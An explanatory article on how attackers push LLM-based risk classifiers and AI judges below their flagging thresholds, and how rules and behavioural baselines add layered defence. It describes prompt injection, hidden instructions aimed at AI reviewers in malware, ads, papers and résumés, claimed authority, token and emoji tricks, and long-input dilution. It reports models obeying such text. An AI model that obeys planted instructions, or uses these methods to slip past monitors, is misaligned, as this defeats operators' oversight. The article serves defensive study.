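# Adversarial manipulation of LLM-based classifiers, and layered defences with rules and behavioural baselines

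## What does it mean for an LLM-based classifier to score a request too low?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies use LLMs to answer requests and, increasingly, to screen them. For example, when an employee asks an internal assistant for a file, a second model, called an LLM-based classifier, reads the request before the assistant acts and scores how dangerous it looks. Ordinary software then compares the score with a fixed limit and allows the request, blocks it, or passes it to a person.

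The person making a request writes much of what the classifier reads, so an attacker can look for wording that makes the classifier score the request too low. Security researchers call this adversarial manipulation. Defenders can train the classifier to resist it. They can also add fixed rules and a statistical record of each user's normal behaviour, so that they don't rely on the classifier alone.

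### Request, score, threshold, decision

Take a company whose assistant can export customer records. Each request x goes to a classifier, which returns a risk score s(x) between 0 and 1, higher meaning riskier. The company has chosen a threshold t of 0.7, and the software applies one line of logic:

flag x if s(x) ≥ t; otherwise let it run.

Requests that score at or above the threshold t are flagged and wait for a human reviewer. A classifier under-scores a malicious request when it scores the request below t, so the definition depends on the threshold as much as on the score. If t is 0.7, a malicious request reaches the reviewer with a score of 0.71 but not with 0.69.

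OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documents a ready-made check for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The check uses a general-purpose model that returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the sample configuration sets the threshold at 0.7.

The score can come about in more than one way. A language model gives every possible next word a raw number, and developers can turn the numbers for two answer words into a probability. If u is the raw number for "unsafe" and v the one for "safe", the formula that Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, apply to existing models is

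s = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v)).

Alternatively, the developer asks the model for a confidence score, say from 1 to 10, and rescales the answer. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed detectors often return only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level, and that many hosted models hide the raw numbers. An operator who gets no numerical score has no threshold to adjust and can only rewrite the instructions.

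### Prompted models, guard models and encoders

The easiest classifier to set up is a general-purpose model prompted with written instructions to judge requests against a policy. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) formalises it as a function of the item being judged and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. An operator can change the policy by editing the prompt, but the results depend heavily on how the prompt is written. On one set of injection attacks, Jawad and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini missed 60 percent with a plain prompt and 19 percent with a prompt that an automatic optimiser had rewritten. With the rewritten prompt, the model also blocked more harmless requests.

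A guard model, such as Llama Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian, is a language model further trained on examples with safety labels so that it answers "safe" or "unsafe" and little else. A text encoder is much smaller. It turns the request into a list of numbers and computes a class probability from them, without generating text.

A small classifier can still catch most malicious prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen defences. An encoder trained for the study caught 96 percent of malicious prompts on test data from the sources it was trained on. Granite Guardian caught 92 percent, and a prompted check caught 85 percent, but only 31 percent of the prompted check's flags were correct. On data from new sources, the encoder still caught 91 percent, but only about half of its flags were correct. The comparison on familiar sources favours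 the encoder, and the prompted check ran on Vicuna-13b, an old open model. With newer models and optimised prompts, Jawad and colleagues found that prompted classifiers did about as well as the best dedicated encoder they tried.

All of these classifiers have to take the attacker's text as input in order to judge it. The exposure is most obvious in a prompted model. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes how applications usually join their own instructions and the outside text into a single string, so that commands in the outside text can pass for instructions. This is called prompt injection. A guard model receives the request inside a similar template. Its extra training narrows the range of answers, but the request is still in the same sequence as the instructions. An encoder has no instructions to override, but it calculates its score from the words of the request,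 so every word an attacker adds or replaces enters that calculation.

### Two error rates and one threshold

A classifier with a threshold can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- missed-attack rate: M(t) = Pr( s(x) < t | x is malicious )
- false-positive rate: F(t) = Pr( s(x) ≥ t | x is harmless )

To estimate M, testers run known malicious requests through the system and measure the share that gets through. If 30 of 200 get through, M is 15 percent. Recall, the share caught, is 1 − M. Testers estimate F in the same way, using harmless requests.

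A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a group of models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10 percent of the harmless items but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Both are small, older models, but the newer gpt-5.4-mini still missed 19 percent of the harmful items. Only one of the seven benchmarks behind the test centres on adversarial prompts, so much of this under-scoring presumably happened without anyone trying to cause it.

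Lowering the threshold can only reduce M and can only increase F; raising it does the opposite. Jacob and colleagues measured this trade on PromptGuard, an encoder from Meta that detects injections. (The missed-attack rates below are 100 percent minus the detection rates they report.)

| Threshold | Missed-attack rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 83.0% | 1.8% |
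| 0.99988 | 87.2% | 1.0% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious. At a threshold of 0.5, where its false-positive rate is 2.9 percent, the detector catches about 23 of them and raises about 288 false alarms, more than twelve for every attack caught. Attacks are usually rarer than that, which makes the ratio worse. Jacob and colleagues therefore set an acceptable false-positive rate first, then find the threshold that achieves it. On the same data, their larger detector missed 5 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and 35 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds using the evaluation data, a choice it says it regrets.

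Error rates also depend on the traffic being classified. Meta had reported that PromptGuard catches 71 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 13 percent in the test by Jacob and colleagues. An operator who uses a vendor's published threshold therefore cannot assume that the published error rates will hold for their own traffic.

Where should the threshold sit? If the score were a true probability, the answer would follow from two costs. Let a needless review cost c and a missed attack cost d. Flagging a request with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s)c, and letting it run has an expected cost of s·d, so flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

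s ≥ c / (c + d).

A threshold of 0.7 would then suit a company for which a needless review costs more than twice as much as a missed attack. A company guarding customer records is very unlikely to be in that position. If one stolen batch of records costs as much as a hundred needless reviews, the formula puts the threshold near 0.01.

In practice the score is rarely a true probability. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main test were overconfident, meaning that the confidence they gave exceeded the share of answers they got right. A simple rescaling shrank this gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it separates malicious from harmless requests no better than before. A threshold of 0.7 is best treated as an arbitrary setting that the operator has to check against labelled examples.

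Sometimes adjusting a classifier's threshold gives little control over its errors. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons in writing before it answers, with 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one. When held to a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. OpenAI's documentation shows a similar problem with gpt-4.1-mini, the default model for its jailbreak check. The model ranks attacks above harmless conversations fairly well overall, but its recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate is zero, while the larger gpt-4.1 reaches 100 percent on the same test. The documentation doesn't explain the difference, but too many harmless conversations probably share the smaller model's top score.

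### Why a small shift in score is enough

The threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision, so an attacker only needs to get the score below it. If rewording a malicious request lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.72, the request still goes to review and the attacker has gained nothing. If the score drops another 0.03, to 0.69, the system releases the records, even though the request is just as harmful as before.

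Log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), better measure how far an attacker has to move a score. For a score built from the "unsafe" and "safe" numbers above, the log-odds are u − v, the difference between the two. The threshold of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85, a score of 0.74 has 1.05, and a score of 0.99 has 4.60. To reach the threshold, the attacker has to lower the log-odds by 0.20 from a score of 0.74 and by 3.75 from a score of 0.99, nearly nineteen times as far. Malicious requests that start just above the threshold are therefore the easiest to push through, and the average fall in score across all attacks is a poor guide to how many of them crossed it.

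Lowering the threshold means an attacker needs a lower score to pass, but it also causes more false alarms. It doesn't stop an attack that the classifier confidently treats as harmless. A malicious request scored at 0.05 gets through whether the threshold is 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1. Strong classifiers make such errors too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds a high rate of wrong decisions made with more than 90 percent confidence in Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guard models in its comparison.

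### Adding a rule and a baseline

The company's other defences use information other than the request's wording. A deterministic rule is a fixed check that always gives the same answer to the same input, with no model involved. A behavioural baseline is a running statistical summary of what one user normally does, typically an average that gives recent days more weight. The software compares each new request with this baseline. The company must still choose how to combine these two signals with the classifier's score, for instance whether one alarm is enough.

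The record-export example uses invented numbers. Requests that score 0.7 or more go to human review. One employee normally exports about 20 records a day, with a standard deviation of 5, so most days fall within about 5 records of the average. A fixed rule also sends any export above 500 records to review.

Suppose someone with access to this employee's account asks for 400 records and supplies a plausible business reason, and the classifier returns 0.55, which is under the threshold. The export is also under the limit of 500, but it is 380 records, or 76 standard deviations, above this employee's daily average, so the baseline flags it. At 600 records, the rule would send the request to review however it was worded. A request for 28 records with the same score of 0.55 is only 1.6 standard deviations above average, and it passes all three checks. A thief could therefore still take some records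 by making small requests over time, and the important question is how many.

### The precedent in spam filtering

Spam filtering had the same problem two decades ago. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described it as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters messages to get them through. The classifier was naive Bayes, which adds up a contribution from each word and compares the total, in log-odds, with a threshold. The paper called the distance between the total and the threshold the gap. The spammer's best strategy is to find the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, and to make them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

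The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each one without changing the original content, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. The filter wrongly flagged two legitimate messages in every case, so an operator watching only for false alarms would not have noticed the additional missed spam.

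Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to account for manipulation. It estimates the chance that each incoming message is a spammer's altered version of a different message. This filter missed 93 messages when the spammer added words, about as many as the ordinary filter missed before any tampering, and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. These results rest on the generous assumptions that the filter has accurate information about which changes the spammer can make and how much effort each one takes, that the spammer chooses the best plan, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. When the filter and the spammer kept adapting to each other in the word-adding version, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled.

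The spammer in this game also knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about an unknown classifier to defeat it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which include filters that add up word scores, and demonstrated them on real spam-filtering data. Keeping the filter's details secret was therefore not enough to protect it.

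## What can an attacker control, observe and repeat?

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, and is written before anyone chooses a defence. Lowd and Meek's question, how much an attacker has to learn about an unknown filter, is one part of it. For a classifier that screens requests, the threat model has to cover which text the attacker writes, what they know about the classifier, what they learn from each attempt, how many attempts they get, and whose account they use. The text matters most for the classifier, while the number of attempts and the account matter more for the rule and the baseline.

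### Whose text does the classifier read?

In the simplest case the attacker writes the whole request, as in the example of the 400 customer records. But an outsider with no account can also write part of the classifier's input. Suppose an honest employee asks the assistant to process a support ticket, and the customer who sent it has included a line addressed to the software. If the classifier reads the ticket along with the request, it reads that line too. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) examined such text on live websites and found that smaller models complied with it in up to 8 percent of cases when they received pages as plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure. The study covers web automation in general, so the figure is only a rough guide to how a risk classifier would behave. The operator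 could leave the ticket out of the classifier's input, but then the classifier couldn't detect an attack in the ticket.

An insider may be able to edit the classifier's instructions. Al Masoud and colleagues review experiments by Maloyan and Namiot in which attacks on the instructions succeeded, on average, 15 percentage points more often than attacks placed in the content under review. They also describe an attack that changes only the written criteria a model judges by. The altered criteria cut accuracy on judgements of harmlessness by up to 27.9 percent, while the model still did well on its standard validation tests. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria higher than the originals, so a colleague who checked such edits only by reading them would probably approve them.

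Control over the training data gives an attacker even more power. In another experiment in the same review, guard models trained on poisoned data classified toxic content as safe more than 80 percent of the time. Much of this research concerns models that grade the quality of an answer, where the attacker wants to raise the score. Someone attacking a risk classifier wants to lower it, which may not be equally easy.

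### What the attacker knows, and what each attempt teaches

Anyone can download an open guard model and test wording against it privately. If the company uses the same model, the attacker knows nearly everything about the classifier except the threshold. A private model reveals less, but the attacker can practise on a stand-in, a different model that does a similar job. Raina and colleagues (also reviewed by Al Masoud and colleagues) found short phrases that inflated the scores given by a small open model, and the same phrases then worked on several larger models. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks carried over from one open model to another 50 to 63 percent of the time.

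Attackers can also manipulate AI-assisted peer review without knowing which model is reviewing. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that reworded abstracts improved AI reviews under this condition. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38 percent of the time. It cost roughly one dollar and took about five minutes per paper.

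Feedback determines how efficiently an attacker can search for a wording that gets through. If the system displays the risk score, the attacker can see that a new wording lowered it from 0.99 to 0.93 and build on that change, even though the request is still blocked. If the system shows only whether the request was blocked, 0.99 and 0.72 look the same, and the attacker learns nothing useful until a wording's score falls below the threshold. Hiding the score is therefore worthwhile, but the decision is harder to hide because the person who asked for the records can tell whether they arrived.

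Sometimes the attacker gets no answer, or gets it months later, as with a manuscript sent to a journal. The attacker can still test the attack on a stand-in. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an automated attack that revises hidden text using ratings from a stand-in reviewer. The real reviewer receives only the finished version, so an operator who counts suspicious requests would see one attempt, however many the attacker had made against the stand-in.

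### The arithmetic of repetition

A classifier that misses 2 percent of malicious requests looks strong, but the figure describes a single attempt. If the classifier misses each attempt with probability q, independently of the others, it catches all n attempts with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one passes is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.02 and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The attacker has an even chance by the 35th attempt and a 95 percent chance by the 149th. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5 percent, the operator would need a missed-attack rate of about 0.05 percent, or one in two thousand.

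The formula also shows how many flags such an attack raises. With q = 0.02, the first success comes on average at the 50th attempt, after 49 flagged requests. If the company locks an account after five flags, the attacker has to succeed within five attempts, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98^5, or just under 10 percent. A simple counter therefore limits repetition more than most improvements to the classifier could, provided that the attacker has only one account and is not practising on a stand-in model.

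Real attempts are rarely independent. An encoder returns the same score for identical text, so resubmitting a blocked request unchanged achieves nothing. A hosted language model's score may vary slightly between runs, so a request scored at 0.71 has some chance of falling below 0.7 on another try, while one scored at 0.99 has almost no chance. Rewording produces more variation, but ten versions of one request still share most of their meaning, and a classifier that detects that meaning will tend to catch all ten. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and the formula then understates the risk.

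An average miss probability of 2 percent can also hide large differences between requests. The table shows four invented cases with the same average. In each case, attempts at the same request are independent, but the miss probability may differ between requests.

| How the 2 percent average arises | Share passing at least once in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses every request 2% of the time | 87% | almost 100% |
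| It misses half of the requests 4% of the time and the rest never | 49% | 50% |
| Miss probabilities follow a Beta distribution (α = 0.4, β = 19.6) | 52% | 80% |
| It always misses 2% of the requests and never misses the rest | 2% | 2% |

A tester who tries each malicious request once can't tell these cases apart. They have to repeat every request many times and look at how the successes are spread.

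Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that each harmful request has its own success probability and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with mean α/(α + β). Averaging over the curve gives the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts. For large n it is approximately

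1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · n^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a single fixed q, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks exponentially. Here it shrinks only as a power of n, because the requests that are left after many failures are mostly the hard ones.

The team tested three automated attack methods on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests from a public test set called HarmBench. Two automatic judges decided whether each answer was harmful. Across the twelve combinations of method, model and judge, between 72 and 100 percent of the requests succeeded at least once in 1,000 attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that only makes random changes to characters did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but it was ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts it had reached 93 percent,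 compared with 75 percent for the trained attacker, so ranking the two by a single attempt would have put the less dangerous one first.

Feng and colleagues also checked how well 100 attempts per request predict the result of 1,000. The obvious method puts each request's observed success rate, q, into 1 − (1 − q)^n, with n = 1,000. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, and nearly always too low, because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.3 percent has a 74 percent chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The Beta method was off by 1.7 points.

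These results measure how often models were persuaded to give harmful answers, not how often a risk classifier scores a request below its threshold. Both target models are small and no longer recent. Every extra attempt also gave the judges another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, which could inflate the totals, and the simulated attackers faced no lockout. The same method can still be used to test classifiers, by repeating each test request, fitting the spread of results, and reporting the risk at the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

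### Whose account is it?

A limit of five flags per account works only if the attacker can't get another account. With 20 accounts, an attacker can again make 100 attempts, and no single account looks especially persistent. Opening accounts is easy on a public service but difficult inside a company, where each account belongs to a named employee.

The account also determines what the baseline can compare new activity with. A new account has no history, so the operator can only compare it with similar users. A long-time account holder produced the account's history and may have shaped it on purpose. A thief using a stolen account is compared with the owner's history and may not know what it contains, which is why the request for 400 records stood out. An insider knows what normal activity looks like and often has a real business reason to cite.

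AI agents complicate the question of identity. An agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as an email program or a database, with that user's authority. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model in which the user and the agent's configuration are trustworthy, but web pages, files and tool outputs may contain an attacker's instructions. An agent that follows those instructions acts with the honest user's permissions, and faster than a person could.

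Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, so a check on each action finds nothing wrong, but together the restarts keep the service down. Exports can add up in the same way. In the earlier example, a single request for 28 records passed all three checks. Thirty such requests in an hour would export 840 records without triggering a rule that applies only to single exports above 500. A check on the running total would flag the second request, which brings the day's exports to 56, more than seven standard deviations above the employee's average.

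The next table applies the three checks from the record-export example to each kind of attacker. The entries follow from what each check takes as input, not from test results.

| Attacker | Classifier (reads the wording) | Rule (reviews any export above 500) | Baseline (compares with the account's past) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account | Can detect, but the attacker writes the request | Can detect | No history; can only compare with similar users |
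| Long-held account | Can detect, but the attacker writes the request | Can detect | Detects a sudden change; may miss a gradual one |
| Stolen account | Can detect, but the attacker writes the request | Can detect | Can detect, unless the thief keeps to the owner's habits |
| Many accounts | Judges each request separately | Misses small exports unless it totals them across accounts | Weak, because each account does little |
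| Insider with ordinary access | Weak, because the business reason may be real | Can detect, but the insider may know the limit | Can detect an export unusual for that person |
| Insider who can edit the classifier's instructions | Unreliable | Can detect, unless the insider can also change the rule | Can detect, unless the insider can also change the records |
| Outsider steering an honest user's AI agent | Can detect if it reads the planted text, which may be addressed to it | Can detect a large export; needs a running total for small ones | Can detect, best if the agent's actions are recorded separately |

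This arrangement is weakest against attackers with many accounts and insiders with write access. The rule and the baseline both work on one account or one export at a time, so the company would also need to check totals across accounts. Insiders with write access can disable the checks themselves, so the company would need a second person to approve configuration changes.

### Text addressed to automated reviewers outside the laboratory

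Attackers already write for automated readers. Evidence that it works is much scarcer.

A package on npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript code, posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and stole access keys and passwords from the machines that installed it. Koi Security, a company that scans such packages, found a sentence in it that had no function in the program and was written to assure any AI reader that the code was legitimate. According to The Hacker News (2025), a user uploaded the package in February 2024, and programmers had since downloaded it 18,988 times. Koi Security does not know whether the sentence fooled any tool. The downloads don't show whether it did, because the registry left the package up even after another scanner identified an earlier version as malicious in 2024. In Koi Security's own scanner, the sentence triggered the alert.

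Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) comes closest to measuring a real attempt. Cloudflare runs customers' code on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026, during routine analysis, its analysts found scripts for disguising internet traffic, one of which had thousands of lines telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. They then added similar text to 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. With a thousand inserted comments, the closest match to the original, five models flagged more scripts than before and two flagged fewer. A smaller amount of text cut one model's detection rate from 90 to 67 percent, so the approach can work against a particular classifier, even though this attacker used too much text.

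Other malware has tried to stop the analysis altogether. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes spyware for Apple computers that carries 38 fake system messages, apparently meant to make an AI analyst abort or refuse its work. SentinelLABS reports no case in which this succeeded. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes an earlier sample containing text addressed to AI security tools, which it failed to deceive. Refusals still matter because if the classifier returns no score, the test "s(x) ≥ t" can't be true, and carelessly written software will let the request run. Sending every request without a valid score to review prevents this. Fixed checks on the code itself are not affected. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) includes an analysis of a similar trick, which notes that pattern-matching and behavioural rules still work.

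Many platforms check advertisements before showing them, which gives fraudulent advertisers a motive to manipulate automated reviewers. In December 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, reported a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, so an attacker can also repeat attempts within a single submission, where a limit on the number of requests has no effect. Unit 42 calls the case a bypass in a heading, but says it knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in use.

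The best-documented cases are in scientific publishing. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 preprints, papers posted before peer review, with text aimed at AI reviewers. Ten demanded a positive review, three asked for acceptance, two did both, and three supplied a detailed outline of the review they wanted. Some job applicants also hide instructions in their résumés. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) cites a study of 196,682 résumés that found them in about 1 percent.

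*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that hidden text has raised AI reviewers' ratings in controlled studies, though some models resist it well. It is not known whether hidden text has ever won a paper a better review in practice. Tomorrow's Publisher reported in November 2026 that Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper after its authors confirmed inserting hidden instructions (*Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*, 2026). Their admission does not show that the instructions changed the outcome.

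Conference organisers have produced better evidence that hidden text reaches the models. The International Conference on Machine Learning, which restricted the use of AI in reviewing, hid instructions in the papers it sent out in 2026, telling any language model to include certain telltale phrases. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that this caught hundreds of reviewers, and Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* puts the share of authors caught at about 2 percent. Models in real use therefore read the hidden text and followed it. However, adding a harmless phrase is a smaller request than changing a verdict, which a model may still refuse to do.

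## How do crafted inputs lower a score, and how far does hardening the classifier help?

Laboratory tests show that inserted text can change a model's verdict as well as add a phrase to its reply. In most of these tests, the attacker tries to raise a grade rather than lower a risk score. Many of the same weaknesses apply, because in both cases the model judges a text whose author is trying to influence the judgement. However, a success rate measured on a grader may not hold for a risk classifier.

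### Text that gives the classifier orders

Developers train language models to follow instructions. A prompted classifier receives the request together with the operator's instructions, so it may follow an instruction in the request instead of the operator's.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had GPT-4.1 grade 100 essays by Estonian 9th-grade pupils on nine criteria, each worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. They then added one sentence to every essay, telling the model to give full marks, and had it grade the essays again. The average rose by 6.43 points. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16. Without the added sentence, GPT-4.1 averaged nearly 18 points on the full set of essays, about 9 below the maximum. If the sample was typical, the average gain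 was roughly 70 percent of the marks still available. The grading prompt put the essay in quotation marks but had no other protection. Karjus and colleagues describe the test as a small investigation of one model and not a systematic analysis.

In the experiments by Maloyan and Namiot that Al Masoud and colleagues review, a plain command succeeded more often than a more complex technique on every model. The highest success rate, 73.8 percent, came from an automated search that repeatedly improved the attack text against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Average success rates were 50 to 68 percent against open models and 27 to 44 percent against GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus, which were leading models at the time but are now old.

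Attackers can also optimise the text mathematically. JudgeDeceiver, another attack in the same review, does this to make a judge choose a particular answer from several. It succeeded 89 to 99 percent of the time on four open models, while the best handwritten text reached about 40 percent. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B also worked 79 percent of the time on GPT-4.

### False context and claimed authority

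An attacker can lower the risk score without giving the classifier instructions. The request for 400 customer records, for example, came with a business reason. A true reason should lower the score, because auditors and support staff do need exports, but the classifier can only judge how plausible the reason sounds, not whether it is true.

Bayes' rule shows what a plausible reason is worth. Suppose the classifier treats the reason as L times as common among harmless requests as among malicious ones. Reading it then divides the odds of malice, s / (1 − s), by L:

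new odds = (1 / L) · s / (1 − s).

A request with a score of 0.74 has odds of 2.85. If L is 1.5, the odds fall to 1.90 and the score to 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7. A request that starts at 0.99 has odds of 99, so L would have to exceed 42 to bring the score below the threshold. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, so these numbers are only illustrative.

The value of L is also wrong for an adversary. Attackers who know that giving a reason helps will always give one, so a reason is at least as common in their requests as in honest ones and shouldn't lower the score. A classifier trained on ordinary text, where most people are honest about why they want something, will tend to give the reason too much weight.

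Maloyan and Namiot also tested attacks based on misleading context. The highest success rate was 67.7 percent, against Gemma-3-27B, a larger open model than the one most vulnerable to the automated search. Another study in the review lists deference to authority among twelve biases that can affect a language model's judgement.

### A risky task presented as another kind of task

A request for customer data can look like a programming exercise. If the classifier identifies the type of task from vocabulary and format, it may apply the standards for harmless programming questions. Some systems also use a separate intent classifier to route each prompt to a model, tool or safety check, and a routing mistake can let a risky request bypass the check meant for it.

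*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) compares ways of sorting prompts into classes such as mathematics, code and general text. All the methods use activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while it reads a prompt. Some train a small classifier on labelled activations. Others calculate only the mean and variance of each class's activations on sample prompts, and assign a new prompt to the class with the most similar statistics.

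Chen and colleagues tested trained classifiers and untrained methods on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Both did very well on easy distinctions, and the trained classifiers were usually more accurate on harder ones, such as telling Java code from Python. But the untrained methods tended to be more stable when the researchers rephrased prompts to include misleading content. They also gave better estimates of uncertainty when a prompt mixed two kinds of task.

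The study shows that a classifier's accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't reliably predict how well it resists disguised ones. This is probably because training gives the most weight to the features that best separate the training examples, and an attacker can often imitate those features. The study doesn't show how often a disguised request would be under-scored, because none of its classes is a risk level.

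### Surface features and shortcuts

If nearly all the malicious examples in a training set share some wording, a classifier can label them correctly by looking for that wording, without learning anything about intent. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express the condition as

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

where φ(x) is a surface feature of the request, z is its label, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A classifier that relies on φ does well on test data collected in the same way as the training data. It can fail when an attacker leaves φ out or adds a feature that the classifier associates with harmless text.

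Some of these features come from the way language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A symbol placed inside a word can break it into unfamiliar parts, although a person still reads the word easily. Wei and colleagues, whose study Al Masoud and colleagues review, tested this with emojis on ten models that label content as safe or unsafe, including Llama Guard, GPT-4 and Claude. Detection of unsafe content fell by 12 percent on average, but in one test, detection by a guard model called ShieldLM fell from 71.9 to 3.5 percent. Emojis with a positive meaning also pushed the models towards a "safe" label.

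### Dilution in long input

An attacker can surround a risky passage with a large amount of harmless text. The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier that averages activations over all tokens, as some of the methods tested by Chen and colleagues do. If a share f of the tokens is risky, with average activation r, and the rest is harmless, with average activation h, the classifier receives

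z = f·r + (1 − f)·h.

When a risky passage of 200 tokens is the whole input, f is 1. When the same passage is part of a 10,000-token document, f is 0.02 and z is almost the same as for a harmless document. A full language model can attend mostly to the risky passage, so the harmless text affects it less, but that text still takes up some of the attention.

Al Masoud and colleagues describe a test of PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba. Conventional attacks failed, but a combination of optimised text and long irrelevant text raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6. The result doesn't separate the effect of the length from that of the optimised text.

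One defence is to split the input into pieces and flag the whole input if any piece looks malicious. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) did this with Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's injection detector, to look for hidden instructions in scientific papers. The detector accepts 512 tokens at a time and the papers averaged about 10,000, so each paper needed at least 24 overlapping windows. Each additional window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window had a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent and the errors were independent, the detector would flag about 11 percent of harmless papers.

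At the recommended threshold, the detector appears to have missed 88.1 percent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 10.6 percent. The paper's main text instead presents 88.1 percent as the share of good papers wrongly rejected. But in the appendix, raising the threshold to 0.9 increases that figure to 93.8 percent and lowers the 10.6 percent figure to 5.4 percent. A higher threshold should increase missed attacks, not wrongful rejections, which suggests that 88.1 percent is the missed-attack rate. Under either reading, the detector was of little use on these papers.

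In tests by Jawad and colleagues, the same detector missed only 13 percent of injections in texts of up to 2,000 characters, but it also blocked 22 percent of the harmless texts. The two studies used different attacks and text lengths, so length may explain only part of the gap.

### Replies the software cannot read

A prompted classifier usually replies in text, and ordinary software must extract the label or score. The model may refuse to answer, or write an explanation that reaches the length limit before giving a score. It may also mention several numbers, and the software may pick the wrong one. An attack can target this extraction step without changing the model's assessment of the request.

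Jawad and colleagues asked their models for a one-word answer and counted every unreadable reply as "allow". This is strict in an experiment, because it counts an unreadable reply to an attack as a missed attack, but the same rule would be dangerous in a working system.

### Does an attack that raises a grade also lower a risk score?

Several of the weaknesses should carry over to risk classifiers, which also receive instructions and data together, can't verify claims, split words into tokens and can miss a short passage in a long document. If a risk score shifted by the same share of its scale as the essay grades did, a request at 0.9 would fall to 0.66 and pass. This only illustrates the size of the shift, since no result links the two scales.

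Other findings probably don't transfer to risk classifiers. JudgeDeceiver makes a model prefer one answer over others, whereas a risk classifier normally scores one request at a time. Al Masoud and colleagues describe answer-checking models that accept a lone punctuation mark as correct in up to 80 or 90 percent of cases. The review attributes this to the model solving the problem itself instead of examining the answer it was given, and risk scoring has no equivalent step.

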